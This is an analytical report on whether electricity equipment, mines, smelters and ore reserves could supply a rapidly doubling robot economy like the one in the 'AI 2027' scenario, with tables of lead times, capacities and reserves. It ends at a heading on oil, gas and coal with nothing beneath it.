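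The transformer shortage followed much slower growth in demand than in the scenarios. US demand for step-up units grew by 274 per cent between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every three years, and demand for substation transformers grew by 116 per cent, doubling about every five and a half. This growth left American buyers an estimated 30 per cent short of power transformers in 2025 and raised unit prices 77 per cent above their 2019 level. Demand that doubled every year would strain transformer factories far more.

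Gas turbines have a similar problem. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market for the largest turbines, and Utility Dive reports that all three book reservations four to five years ahead. A Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that the market is "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained". In August 2026 the three companies had commitments for 116, 69 and 35 gigawatts respectively, according to Jaffe (2026). If all of those turbines powered robots and ran at a 60 per cent load factor, they would supply about 6.6 million robots on the wide account and 94 million on the middle one.

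GE Vernova expected its gas turbine output to reach 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, and it aims for 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Output would thus grow by half in about four years, a doubling time of nearly seven years. Orders are growing faster. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* reports that the company expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, later forecast 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which he said would leave the company effectively sold out through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*.

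### Permits, queues and factory slots

| Step | Time now | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar or wind farm | 1–5 years | Land, permits and finance, then usually a year or two of building |
| US grid connection | Over 5 years to operation | Studies, waiting and grid upgrades |
| New high-voltage line | 7 years or more | Permits, then building |
| Cables | 2–3 years, over 5 for direct current | Waiting for a factory slot |
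| Large transformer | 2.5–4 years | Waiting for a factory slot |
| Large gas turbine | 4–5 years | Waiting for a factory slot |

The times for cables come from an IEA survey of industry leaders, reported by NS Energy. Buyers now wait about twice as long for cables and large transformers as in 2021, but the IEA names permitting as the main cause of delay in transmission projects, particularly in rich countries.

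A government that waived permits, as the United States and China do for the special zones in *AI 2027*, could therefore save years on solar farms, connections and lines, but it would do little to shorten the wait for cables, transformers and turbines. A transformer takes only some months to build, and the rest of the delay is spent waiting for manufacturers to fill earlier orders. A government could give robot factories priority, but that would move the shortage to other buyers, and it would stop helping once the robot economy needed more equipment than manufacturers make.

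After that, the factories have to grow. Strazik expects to install about 80 per cent of the equipment for GE Vernova's expansion by the end of 2027, and says that new machines usually take 6 to 12 months to reach planned output. A determined manufacturer might therefore double its capacity in two or three years. Expansion is slow today partly because turbine makers lost a great deal of money when American orders collapsed in the early 2000s, and they hesitate to build for a boom that may end. Buyers could overcome some of that caution by paying years in advance, and they have started to do so.

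### The Texas pause

Public opposition can also stop connections. Texas has attracted data centres because its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), used to connect large customers quickly. By August 2026 ERCOT had received requests for 474 gigawatts of grid power from more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, while the state's demand had peaked at a record 91 gigawatts on 22 July (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

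On 3 August, amid a public backlash, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres in the queue and barred new approvals until it was complete. ERCOT halted its study of a first batch of large customers the same day. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects that would draw about 200 gigawatts (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT had already planned to check these projects, but the order put the checks first and added requirements. Developers must disclose details including their tax breaks, water use, owners and sources of power (The National Law Review, 2026, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*).

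The state added a second pause on 21 September, when Abbott told the Texas environmental regulator to stop issuing permits that data centres had requested. According to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, and some news reports took this to mean the whole freeze was over. But as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Its audit reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

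ERCOT's sorting of the queue in September suggests how much of the demand is real. It conditionally placed 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 158 with 127.9 gigawatts in a second tier for further study. It excluded 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts, about three-fifths of the capacity it sorted. Even the top tier equals almost three-quarters of the state's record peak. For a robot stock that doubles every year, the nearly four months between the order and 28 November would be about a third of the doubling time. The scenarios assume that governments will speed up construction as the stakes rise, but Texas slowed it, although it is usually among the states most welcoming to builders.

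### Power without the grid

Developers who need power quickly can generate it on site. *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Mondaq, 2026) advises Texas developers to consider this if speed matters, and sites that never connect to ERCOT's grid may be exempt from the governor's order. On-site plants usually run on gas, using small turbines based on aircraft engines or rows of piston engines. These burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than a large plant but tend to arrive sooner. GE Vernova signed contracts for 61 of these smaller turbines and 52 heavy-duty ones in the second quarter of 2026.

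Solar panels and batteries are the main alternative. A steady 100 megawatts is enough for 5,000 robots on the wide account or about 70,000 on the middle one. Supplying it with panels that have a 20 per cent load factor takes 500 megawatts of them, covering roughly 10 square kilometres, and about 1,500 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a night. Cloudy weeks would take several times as much storage, so designers usually include some gas generators.

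The best-known case of on-site power is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. By xAI's account, it took 122 days from the start of work to operation. xAI saved much of the time by using a disused appliance factory and gas turbines that arrived on trailers. The local grid could supply only a few megawatts at first, and a 150-megawatt substation opened in spring 2025, many months after the computers started. xAI initially ran the turbines without air permits, maintaining that temporary units did not need them. Residents and environmental groups objected, and the county later issued a permit for 15 turbines.

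Four months is fast for a site of that size, but larger sites need more machines than anyone can rent. MarketBeat reports that GE Vernova has a contract with SoftBank, a Japanese investor, for nearly 8 gigawatts at a single site in Ohio. GE Vernova has collected more than half of the contract's value but doesn't expect shipments to rise materially until 2028 and 2029. On-site generation lets a builder avoid the connection queue and the transmission line, but a builder who needs gigawatts has to wait for turbines instead, as would a robot zone that ran on gas.

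Solar panels are easier to get, since Chinese factories can already make considerably more than the world installs. A zone that ran on them would mainly need land, batteries and transformers. On the wide account, though, each robot would need about 100 kilowatts of panels at a 20 per cent load factor, so the 647 gigawatts installed worldwide in 2025 would serve fewer than 7 million robots, even on sunny sites.

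### Supply and rival demand to 2030

The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that world electricity consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, a rate that would double it in about 20 years. The extra 5,400 TWh a year is an average of 616 GW. If all of it went to robots, it could supply 440 million of them on the middle account, more than the 320 million in the stock after five doublings. On the wide account it could supply 31 million, fewer than the 40 million after two doublings.

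Most of the new supply should come from solar and wind. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that output from renewables will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, with more than 600 TWh from solar panels. At the 2025 ratio of output to panels, this takes about 600 gigawatts of new panels a year, or about 3,000 gigawatts by 2030. The forecast in effect assumes that installation continues at roughly the 2025 rate. National targets can be steeper. India wants 500 gigawatts of non-fossil capacity by 2030, up from 267 in December 2025, which implies a doubling time of five and a half years.

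The solar forecast could easily be too low, as the agency's earlier ones repeatedly were. Solar output has grown more than tenfold since 2015, according to Ember. If it kept growing by 30 per cent a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach about 10,300 TWh in 2030, and the increase from 2025 would average 860 gigawatts. That would supply 43 million robots on the wide account, enough for two doublings from 10 million if nobody else used any of the increase. Grids would also have to keep up. The IEA says that even its forecast requires annual grid spending to rise by about half from today's $400 billion.

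Other customers will want this electricity. Buildings, in which the IEA includes data centres, account for 49 per cent of the expected growth in demand. Almost half of that comes from air conditioning, data centres and heat pumps. Transport accounts for more than 10 per cent, mostly for electric vehicles. The European Union is likely to add roughly 300 TWh of demand by 2030, over 100 TWh of it for electric vehicles. Households with a new heat pump or electric car would not easily give up their supply to a robot factory, and governments have reasons to protect them.

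Data centres also compete with robots for electricity, though robots would use some of their computing. They consumed 788 TWh in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, which is about 2.4 per cent of world generation. The IEA expects American electricity demand to grow by more than 420 TWh by 2030, with data centres accounting for about half of the increase. That half averages 24 gigawatts, enough to run the computing for 65 million robots at Binder's central figure of 0.37 kilowatts per robot. But AI companies are building those data centres to train models and serve paying customers, so robot operators would have to outbid both uses to run that many robots.

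## How fast can mines, smelters and steelworks be opened?

On the wide account, which counts all the industry behind the robots, demand for copper and steel passes today's world output during the second doubling, well before demand for electricity does the same. Builders can finish a furnace for either metal in two or three years, but a mine takes about 16 years on average from the discovery of the deposit to first production.

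### From a drill hole to a working mine

A mining company usually starts with soil samples and magnetic surveys, then drills a few holes where the results look promising. If the rock cores contain enough metal, it drills many more on a tighter grid, because the ore in one hole helps to predict the ore next to it. Engineers then do a feasibility study, in which they design the mine, the mill that crushes the rock and concentrates the metal, and the dam that holds the waste. They compare the cost with the prices they expect, and many projects end at this stage. This work can take years and sometimes over a billion dollars, according to *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), an S&P Global study that the US National Mining Association supported.

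The company also needs permits and money. On US federal land it submits a plan of operations, and the agencies often take years to decide whether the plan is complete. They can begin the environmental impact statement only after that, and the government estimates that it takes about four years. Lenders seldom commit construction money before the company has the main permits. To build the mine, the company strips away barren rock or sinks shafts, and builds the mill, the waste dam and often a road and a power line. Output then rises towards the planned level over months or years, a phase called ramp-up.

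Bonakdarpour and colleagues give the average length of these stages, in years, for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

| Metal (number of mines) | Discovery, drilling and studies | Decision to build | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
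| All (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

The table has no separate column for permits because companies apply for them both during the studies and while they wait to build. Construction takes a little over two years, about a seventh of the total, and much of the rest is waiting. S&P Global found that the Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, 12 of them between the end of the studies and first production, while the project changed owners and struggled to raise money.

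The figures stop at first production, so they leave out ramp-up, which is slow at large underground mines. Oyu Tolgoi in Mongolia began producing copper from an open pit in 2013 and from the richer ore far beneath it in 2023, and its output was still rising in 2026.

### Finished mines and stuck ones

S&P Global has since enlarged the sample. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers 203 operating mines both discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025, with an average lead time of 14 years. Another 29 projects have completed feasibility studies but not opened, and their expected lead time averages nearly 30 years. The average for all 232 is 16 years. The 30-year figure depends partly on S&P Global's own estimates of opening dates, which it used where the owner gave none.

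Averaging only finished mines understates lead times because the slowest projects haven't finished yet, most clearly in the United States. The three finished American mines in the 127-mine sample, none of them on federal land, averaged 13 years. Bonakdarpour and colleagues added ten unfinished American projects, assumed that any without a start date would open in 2030, and got almost 29 years. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025), an update that included fewer unfinished projects worldwide, gives 19 years for the United States. With unfinished projects included, Zambia averages 34 years, Canada 27 and Australia 20. *Report Shows U.S. Mining Projects Face Nearly 29-Year Delay* (Metals Wire, 2024) names Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Laos as faster countries. Lead times for individual finished mines range from 6 to 32 years.

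Lead times also seem to be getting longer. Mines that opened between 2005 and 2009 took an average of 12.7 years from discovery, while those that opened between 2020 and 2024 took 17.8. S&P Global attributes the rise to longer studies and more time spent obtaining finance and construction permits. The 1990s average of about six years is a less reliable comparison because the sample starts with discoveries made in 1990, so no mine in it that opened by 1999 could have taken more than ten years.

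The usual estimate for opening a copper mine is 17 years. S&P Global and the IEA's 2026 outlook both give this figure, according to the trade-press article *Acid test* (2026), and so does the research firm BloombergNEF, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Copper surplus masks looming $332B mine shortfall* (2026). The three estimates may well rely on the same data.

A robot economy could start with the many known deposits that nobody mines, but a known deposit can still be far from production. Geologists discovered the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, under land that Native American tribes consider sacred. The project cleared its biggest federal hurdle in March 2026, when its final environmental impact statement won approval and a court let the company take ownership of the land. It still needs state permits for water, air and waste, and the ore lies a kilometre down. Rio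 Tinto's copper chief now says production could slip to the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the discovery.

Governments can also withdraw approval. Ecuador issued an environmental licence for the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked it four months later, after farmers and Indigenous groups protested that the site was near an important water source.

### Expanding existing mines

Expanding a working mine avoids much of the delay in opening a new one. The company already controls the land, has studied the geology and has a road, a power line and usually a mill. S&P Global left some satellite mines out of its 2023 sample because they would use existing infrastructure, so its averages mostly describe mines built from scratch.

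Expansions of existing mines make up 48 per cent of the new copper supply in S&P Global's list of projects, and new mines make up the rest. Barrick is expanding its Lumwana mine in Zambia, which should roughly double the mine's copper output. It finished the feasibility study at the end of 2024 and aims for first production from the new pit in 2028. Doubling the output of a mine that already has power and a workforce therefore takes three or four years, several times as long as the robot stock takes to double in the scenarios.

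Many expansions only keep output from falling. The IEA raised its 2035 forecast for Peru by almost 300,000 tonnes a year, partly because the Antamina mine will stay open longer than planned, and its forecast for Canada by 200,000 tonnes after the government approved an extension at Highland Valley. Expansions have also lost most of their cost advantage over new mines. *Acid test*, citing the IEA's outlook, reports that the capital needed per tonne of added capacity has risen by 65 per cent since 2020, to a level that used to be typical of new mines.

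### The fastest cases

Mining has sometimes grown much faster than these averages suggest, and Indonesian nickel is the best-known example. Indonesia's government banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020, to make foreign buyers build smelters in the country. Chinese companies built these smelters, with coal power stations beside them to run them. Indonesian mines produced about 0.77 million tonnes (Mt) of nickel in 2020 and 2.2 Mt in 2024, about three-fifths of the world total.

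Indonesia's nickel lies in soft, weathered rock near the surface, and geologists had mapped much of it decades earlier, so mining could start with little preparation. The type of ore does not fully explain the speed, because the Goro mine in New Caledonia works similar ore and took 28 years to open, delayed by funding problems, changes of ownership and protests. Indonesia's rapid expansion also did harm. Miners cleared forest and muddied rivers, and an explosion at a nickel smelter in December 2023 killed 21 workers.

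Chinese companies have also opened copper mines quickly in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Canadian company Ivanhoe Mines found the Kamoa deposit in 2008 and the neighbouring Kakula deposit in 2016, and developed the two with the Chinese miner Zijin. Production began in May 2021, nearly 13 years after the first discovery and five years after the second, and reached about 437,000 tonnes of copper in 2024. Another Chinese company, CMOC, bought the nearby Kisanfu deposit in late 2020 and was producing copper there by 2023. Kisanfu and an expansion of CMOC's older mine at Tenke Fungurume raised the company's Congolese copper output from about 250,000 tonnes in 2022 to 650,000 in 2024.

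CMOC saved time by not needing a smelter. It dissolves the copper out of the ore with sulphuric acid and recovers pure metal at the mine by passing a current through the solution. The drawback is that this process depends on acid. About half of the world's seaborne sulphur, the raw material for the acid, passed through the Strait of Hormuz until the conflict in the Middle East effectively closed it in February 2026. China stopped exporting sulphuric acid in May. By the time of the IEA's outlook, some producers reportedly had only 30 to 60 days of sulphur or acid left. At Kamoa-Kakula, flooding in 2025 cut output to almost a third below plan, and *Acid test* reports that 2026 production will still be below the 2024 level.

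Lithium grew about as fast as Indonesian nickel. Pilbara Minerals began drilling at Pilgangoora in Western Australia in late 2014 and shipped its first lithium concentrate in October 2018. World output rose from about 83,000 tonnes of lithium in 2020 to 240,000 in 2024. So many mines had opened at once that prices then collapsed, and some of the mines closed again. Companies that specialise in lithium cut their investment by around 40 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). A sudden boom in robots could easily cause a similar cycle, because mine owners who remember the last collapse would hesitate to build for the next peak. Lithium is also a small industry, with about a hundredth of copper's output by weight.

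### Furnaces are faster than mines

The table compares these cases with growth in bulk mining and metal processing. The figures are rounded from national and US Geological Survey statistics.

| Case | Output at start (Mt) | Output at end (Mt) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOC's copper in Congo, 2022–2024 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.5 years |
| Indonesian nickel, 2020–2024 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 2.6 years |
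| World lithium, 2020–2024 | 0.083 | 0.24 | 2.6 years |
| Guinean bauxite, 2015–2024 | 18 | 130 | 3.2 years |
| Congolese copper, all mines, 2020–2024 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 years |
| Chinese aluminium, 2000–2010 | 2.8 | 16 | 4.0 years |
| Chinese steel, 2000–2010 | 128 | 639 | 4.3 years |
| World mined copper, 2010–2025 | 16 | 23 | 29 years |

As with electricity, output doubled fastest where it started smallest. The growth in aluminium and steel is more impressive than it looks in the table because China kept up the pace for a decade, and in steel it added about six times what America now makes in a year. World copper mining grew far more slowly than anything else in the table, despite Congo's boom, because output at many older mines falls every year.

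A smelter or steelworks is quicker to open than a mine because it doesn't have to be built on an ore deposit. Its owner can choose a site with a port and cheap power, copy an existing design and buy ore from several mines. An aluminium smelter consists of hundreds of identical cells in which an electric current splits aluminium from oxygen. Chinese contractors have typically finished large smelters in one or two years, often with a coal power station next door. In 2017 China capped its aluminium smelting capacity at about 45 Mt a year. Production is now close to that, and Chinese companies are building their next smelters abroad, especially in Indonesia.

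The power station is the harder part to build. Smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, so a smelter that makes a million tonnes of aluminium a year draws 1.7 gigawatts day and night, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Doubling the world's output of 74 Mt would take another 127 gigawatts, more than the 97 gigawatts by which world electricity demand grew in 2025. On the wide account, the first doubling from 10 to 20 million robots needs 30 Mt of aluminium, and smelting it in one year would take 51 gigawatts. The supply also has to be steady, because the molten metal in the cells can freeze and ruin them if the current stops for more than a few hours. Electricity would therefore be the main constraint on making more aluminium for robots, since bauxite mining has expanded quickly to meet demand, as it did in Guinea.

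Copper smelting capacity has grown faster than the supply of concentrate, the enriched ore that smelters process. By S&P Global's figures, the industry added 8 Mt of smelting capacity in the past ten years, while mines raised their yearly output of concentrate by only 3 Mt. Most of the new capacity is in China, whose share of the world total rose from around 15 per cent in 2005 to 50 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA. Smelters now compete so hard for concentrate that the standard fee mines pay them to process it fell to zero for 2026.

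Many furnaces are therefore partly idle. The IEA puts utilisation at around 85 per cent in China and below 70 per cent elsewhere. World capacity is 29 Mt, about half of it in China, so at least 6 Mt is unused. The first doubling on the wide account takes 15 Mt of copper, and this spare capacity could process about two-fifths of it if miners could supply the concentrate.

China's speed would be difficult to reproduce elsewhere. Refineries for critical minerals cost from 20 to over 150 per cent more to build outside the country that dominates each market. S&P Global estimates that a copper smelter in the West would cost one to four billion dollars. It would probably also face long disputes over permits.

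### Idle steelworks

Steel has the most spare capacity. The world's steelmaking capacity is usually estimated at close to 2,500 Mt a year, and steelworks made 1,849 Mt in 2025. The unused 600 Mt or so would equip between 5 and 6 million robots a year on the wide account. But furnaces need repairs, and few steelworks run above 90 per cent of capacity for long. If all steelworks ran at 90 per cent, they would make about 400 Mt more than in 2025, enough to equip fewer than 4 million robots on the wide account or to build the bodies of 30 billion on the narrow one.

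Ore would probably run short before the furnaces reached full capacity. Blast-furnace steelmaking uses about 1.6 tonnes of iron ore per tonne of steel, so another 400 Mt of steel made this way would need about 640 Mt more ore, equal to a quarter of the roughly 2,500 Mt that the world's mines now produce. Some of the idle furnaces are electric and need much less ore because they mostly melt scrap. But scrap comes from old buildings and machines, so its supply cannot rise suddenly.

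Simandou, a range of hills in Guinea with very rich ore, is the newest large iron mine and gives an idea of how soon more ore could arrive. Rio Tinto received its first exploration licence there in 1997, but disputes over ownership, two coups and the cost of a railway of about 600 kilometres delayed the project for a quarter of a century. Most of the construction took place after 2022, and the first ship left in late 2025. The owners plan to raise output to 120 Mt a year over about two and a half years. That is enough ore to make 75 Mt of steel, or about 700,000 robots a year on the wide account.

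### What should arrive by 2030

Given these lead times, most of the metal that new mines will deliver by 2030 has to come from projects that companies have already studied and financed. Copper forecasters disagree about how much these projects will produce. S&P Global expects copper mine output to rise from 23 Mt in 2025 to a peak of 27 Mt in 2030. Unless companies invest more, it expects output to fall to 22 Mt by 2040, partly because ore grades are declining.

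The next two years look weaker than that. The International Copper Study Group, an organisation of copper-producing and copper-using countries, originally expected world mine output to grow by 2.3 per cent in 2026. In April it cut this to 1.6 per cent, which would bring output to 23.56 Mt, according to NDTV Profit's *ICSG Sees Global Copper Demand At 28.7 Million Tonnes in 2026* (2026). By October it expected only 1.3 per cent, followed by 3.1 per cent in 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026). Chile's copper commission, Cochilco, instead forecasts a fall of 0.6 per cent in 2026 and a recovery to 24.08 Mt in 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Chile copper outlook worsens as price forecast rises* (2026). Output would then have to grow by almost 4 per cent a year to reach S&P Global's 27 Mt in 2030.

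Accidents account for part of the shortfall. Disruptions cut copper output by 1.5 Mt in 2025, over 6 per cent of world supply, and S&P Global now assumes that the industry will lose 4 to 6 per cent of production this way every year. Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the largest copper mines, had a deadly mudflow in September 2025. It produced about half its 2024 volume that year, and the IEA does not expect a full recovery until 2028.

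The Copper Study Group nevertheless forecasts a small surplus of refined copper, 104,000 tonnes in 2026 and 368,000 in 2027, because refineries also use scrap and stored concentrate. The whole 2027 surplus would supply 74 million robots on the narrow account, 18 million if their computers are included, and only about 245,000 on the wide account.

After that, forecasters expect a copper shortage. BloombergNEF expects it to begin in 2028 and reach 3 Mt, or 8 per cent of consumption, by 2035. It estimates that avoiding the shortage would take $332 billion of investment in new mines. The IEA expects mines to fall about 25 per cent short of what is needed in 2035, down from the 30 per cent it forecast a year earlier. The two organisations' percentages are not directly comparable, because the IEA's is a share of the newly mined copper needed and BloombergNEF's is a share of all consumption, including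 recycled metal. In both forecasts, demand grows mostly because of power grids, electric vehicles and data centres, so a robot boom would widen the gap.

BloombergNEF expects the world to have enough aluminium and steel capacity to meet ordinary demand until 2050. The next table gives estimates of how much more of each metal could be available in 2030 than in 2025 and how many robots a year it would equip. The aluminium figure adds the 5.7 Mt of capacity unused in 2025 to a guess of 4 Mt for announced smelters, mainly in Indonesia and India. It assumes that smelters in the Middle East, which make about 8 per cent of the world's aluminium and had to cut production in 2026, recover fully. The iron ore figure is a rough sum of Simandou and smaller projects in Australia and Brazil.

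| Material | Output in 2025 (Mt) | Possible addition by 2030 (Mt a year) | Robots a year, narrow account | Robots a year, wide account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 23 | 4 | 800 million | 2.7 million |
| Aluminium | 74 | 10 | 500 million | 3.3 million |
| Iron ore | about 2,500 | 200 | 10 billion | 1.2 million |

Doubling the stock from 10 to 20 million robots in one year means equipping 10 million more. On the wide account, the capacity additions expected by 2030 would supply between an eighth and a third of the metal needed, even if no other customer took the new metal. The rest would have to come from existing industry, either from plant that now serves people or metal that would otherwise go to other buyers.

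Magnets are the exception because they are a limit even on the narrow account. The IEA's earlier *Outlook for key minerals* found that mines already planned should supply enough rare earths in 2035, though mostly from China. Much less would be available to buyers who wanted to avoid China, whose export controls have already delayed robot makers. According to the IEA, announced mines outside China could deliver nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035, but plants to separate them could handle under 40,000 tonnes, and plants that make the metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000.

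Magnet plants are slow to spread partly because of the equipment. The most advanced method of adding dysprosium, which protects magnets from heat, is heavily patented. Only one company outside China sells the machines for it, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. If each humanoid needs a little over a kilogram of rare earths, 18,000 tonnes would be enough for about 16 million robots a year, provided car makers and wind turbine builders got none. In the *AI 2027* scenario, factories are building 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028.

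## Is there enough ore and fuel?

Metal supply is limited by long lead times at mines, which restrict the rate of extraction, and by the total amount in the ground. Geologists know of enough copper for decades of present demand, so a shortage in the next few years would come from the lead times. If the robot stock keeps doubling, the total will eventually become a limit too, because each doubling takes as much metal as all the earlier ones together.

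### Reserves and resources

Reserves are ore that companies could mine at a profit today. Resources also include ore that is too poor or too remote to mine profitably yet, and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) compares reserves to a working inventory, because companies drill only as much as they need for their plans. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes (Mt). Miners have since produced about 712 Mt, and reserves are now 980 Mt.

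Dividing reserves by yearly output doesn't give the date when a metal runs out. The International Copper Association (2018) calculated this ratio for copper at intervals since 1950 and got 26 to 61 years, most often around 40. It is 43 today. Reserve estimates can also change suddenly. According to USGS's *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), a correction in May cut the estimate of Brazil's rare-earth reserves from 21 to 11 Mt.

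The table uses the current figures from *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026) and Flanagan. These are in billions of tonnes of metal, and the aluminium row assumes four tonnes of bauxite per tonne of metal. The last two columns show how many robots the metal would equip on the wide account if all of it went to robots.

| Metal | Output in 2025 | Reserves | Resources | Robots from reserves | Robots from resources |
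|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.6 | 87 | over 260 | 870 million | 2.6 billion |
| Aluminium | 0.11 | 7.3 | 14–19 | 2.4 billion | 4.6–6.3 billion |
| Copper | 0.023 | 0.98 | 5.0 | 650 million | 3.3 billion |

If the stock starts at 10 million robots, copper reserves last almost exactly six doublings, iron reserves run out during the seventh and aluminium reserves during the eighth. Iron and copper resources run out during the ninth doubling, and aluminium resources during the ninth or tenth. If each robot needs only 5 kilograms of copper, as in the narrow account, copper reserves alone would be enough for almost 200 billion robots.

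Iron looks scarcer here than geologists usually consider it. Tuck's figure for resources is a minimum, and iron makes up about 5 per cent of the Earth's crust, so miners could move on to lower-grade rock. The copper figure is more speculative, because geologists have identified only 1.5 billion of the 5 billion tonnes and expect to find the rest.

### Metal accumulates and fuel burns

Copper in a cable can be recycled after thirty years, but coal is used up when it heats a furnace. Because metal lasts and can be reused, doubling the amount in use means mining roughly as much as all earlier generations did. The same doubling takes only enough fuel to make and run the new plant.

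Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* overestimates the copper in use by counting nearly all of the roughly 800 Mt ever mined. The International Copper Association estimates that two-thirds of the copper produced in the last hundred years is still in use, which would be about 530 Mt. The rest is in landfills or abandoned cables, or has corroded. Doubling the copper in use would then take about a third less new copper than Binder calculates, so his results on falling ore grades are somewhat pessimistic.

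### What falling copper grades cost

Miners usually take the richest ore first. The average copper ore held about 2 per cent metal in 1900 and holds about 0.5 per cent now. In Chile, grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while energy use at the country's copper mines rose by 46 per cent.

Binder projects this trend using published curves of how much copper the world's deposits contain at each grade. He works out how low a grade miners would have to use to supply economies of different sizes. He then assumes that the capital needed per tonne of copper rises in inverse proportion to the grade, because halving the grade doubles the rock to be crushed. Smelting costs don't change, since smelters get concentrate of the same quality whatever the ore grade.

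The grades and multipliers in the table come from Binder. The new copper figures are scaled proportionally from his 800 Mt, and the last column converts them into robots at 1.5 tonnes each.

| Size of economy | New copper (Mt) | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Capital per tonne | Doubling of the robot stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.50% | 200 t | 1.0 | – |
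| 2 times | 800 | 0.37% | 270 t | 1.4 | 6th |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 400 t | 2.0 | 8th |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 670 t | 3.3 | 9th |

Studies differ on the inverse rule. A study of 34 metals across the whole supply chain found that energy use rises more slowly, with the 0.6th power of the ratio between the grades. At that rate the last multiplier would be 2.1 instead of 3.3. Another study, of mining and milling alone, found a steeper rise, because poorer ore usually also needs finer grinding.

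The tenfold case is doubtful for a different reason. By Binder's own account, conventional mills stop working well at about 0.2 per cent copper, so ore of 0.15 per cent would need a process that industry does not have. The 7,200 Mt required is also more than all the copper Flanagan lists, discovered and undiscovered. Even with the lower estimate of copper in use, a tenfold stock would take about 4,800 Mt, nearly all of Flanagan's total. Binder says smooth extrapolation probably breaks down at this point. The fivefold case already needs more than twice the copper geologists have identified, so explorers would have to find the rest within a few years.

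Near 0.1 per cent copper, miners would face a much larger jump in cost. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals occur in two different forms. In ore, copper forms its own minerals, usually sulphides. A mill can grind the rock to powder, blow air bubbles through a slurry of it and skim off the sulphide grains that stick to the bubbles. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace iron or magnesium inside silicate crystals. Grinding cannot free them, so the whole rock must be broken down chemically. Binder cites estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Skinner (1979) warned in *Earth resources* that tin, silver, lead, zinc and many other metals face the same problem.

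If mining and milling take 45 of the 60 megajoules needed to produce a kilogram of copper, copper from ordinary rock would take about 4,500 megajoules per kilogram even at the lower estimate. The 1.5 tonnes of copper required for each robot would then need nearly 7,000 gigajoules, over three times the energy for its 100 tonnes of steel. Buyers would switch to other metals that could do the job before paying for that much energy.

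### Iron, aluminium, nickel and dysprosium

Abundant metals such as iron and aluminium have no such barrier, because they form their own minerals in ordinary rock. Binder applies similar reasoning to them and to several scarcer metals.

| Metal | Capital per tonne, economy 2 times larger | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
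| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The richest iron ores contain about 65 per cent iron and the poorest ores mined contain about 30 per cent, so costs cannot rise much as miners move from the richest to the poorest. For aluminium, Merrill notes that most producing countries have "essentially inexhaustible" amounts in clays and other materials that are unprofitable to use today. Electricity for smelting would run short long before these materials did.

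In one comparison of nine metals, nickel has the least favourable distribution, with only 1.7 per cent of the known total in the richest tenth of deposits, against 15 to 20 per cent for iron and zinc. Stewart (2026), in *Nickel*, estimates the world's nickel resources at over 350 million tonnes, mostly on land, and cites a separate estimate of 4.5 billion tonnes on the seabed, where nobody mines nickel commercially yet. Robots need nickel mainly for batteries, and makers can choose battery types without it.

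Dysprosium production is expensive to expand because the metal comes mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. According to Binder, getting more of it means mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in rare earths. A robot with 100 grams of dysprosium in its magnets would therefore require 5 to 10 kilograms of rare earths, although the magnets contain little more than one kilogram. The rest would pile up unsold. But 100 grams per robot is such a small part of the robot economy that growth would hardly slow even if dysprosium cost seven times as much.

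### Oil, gas and coal

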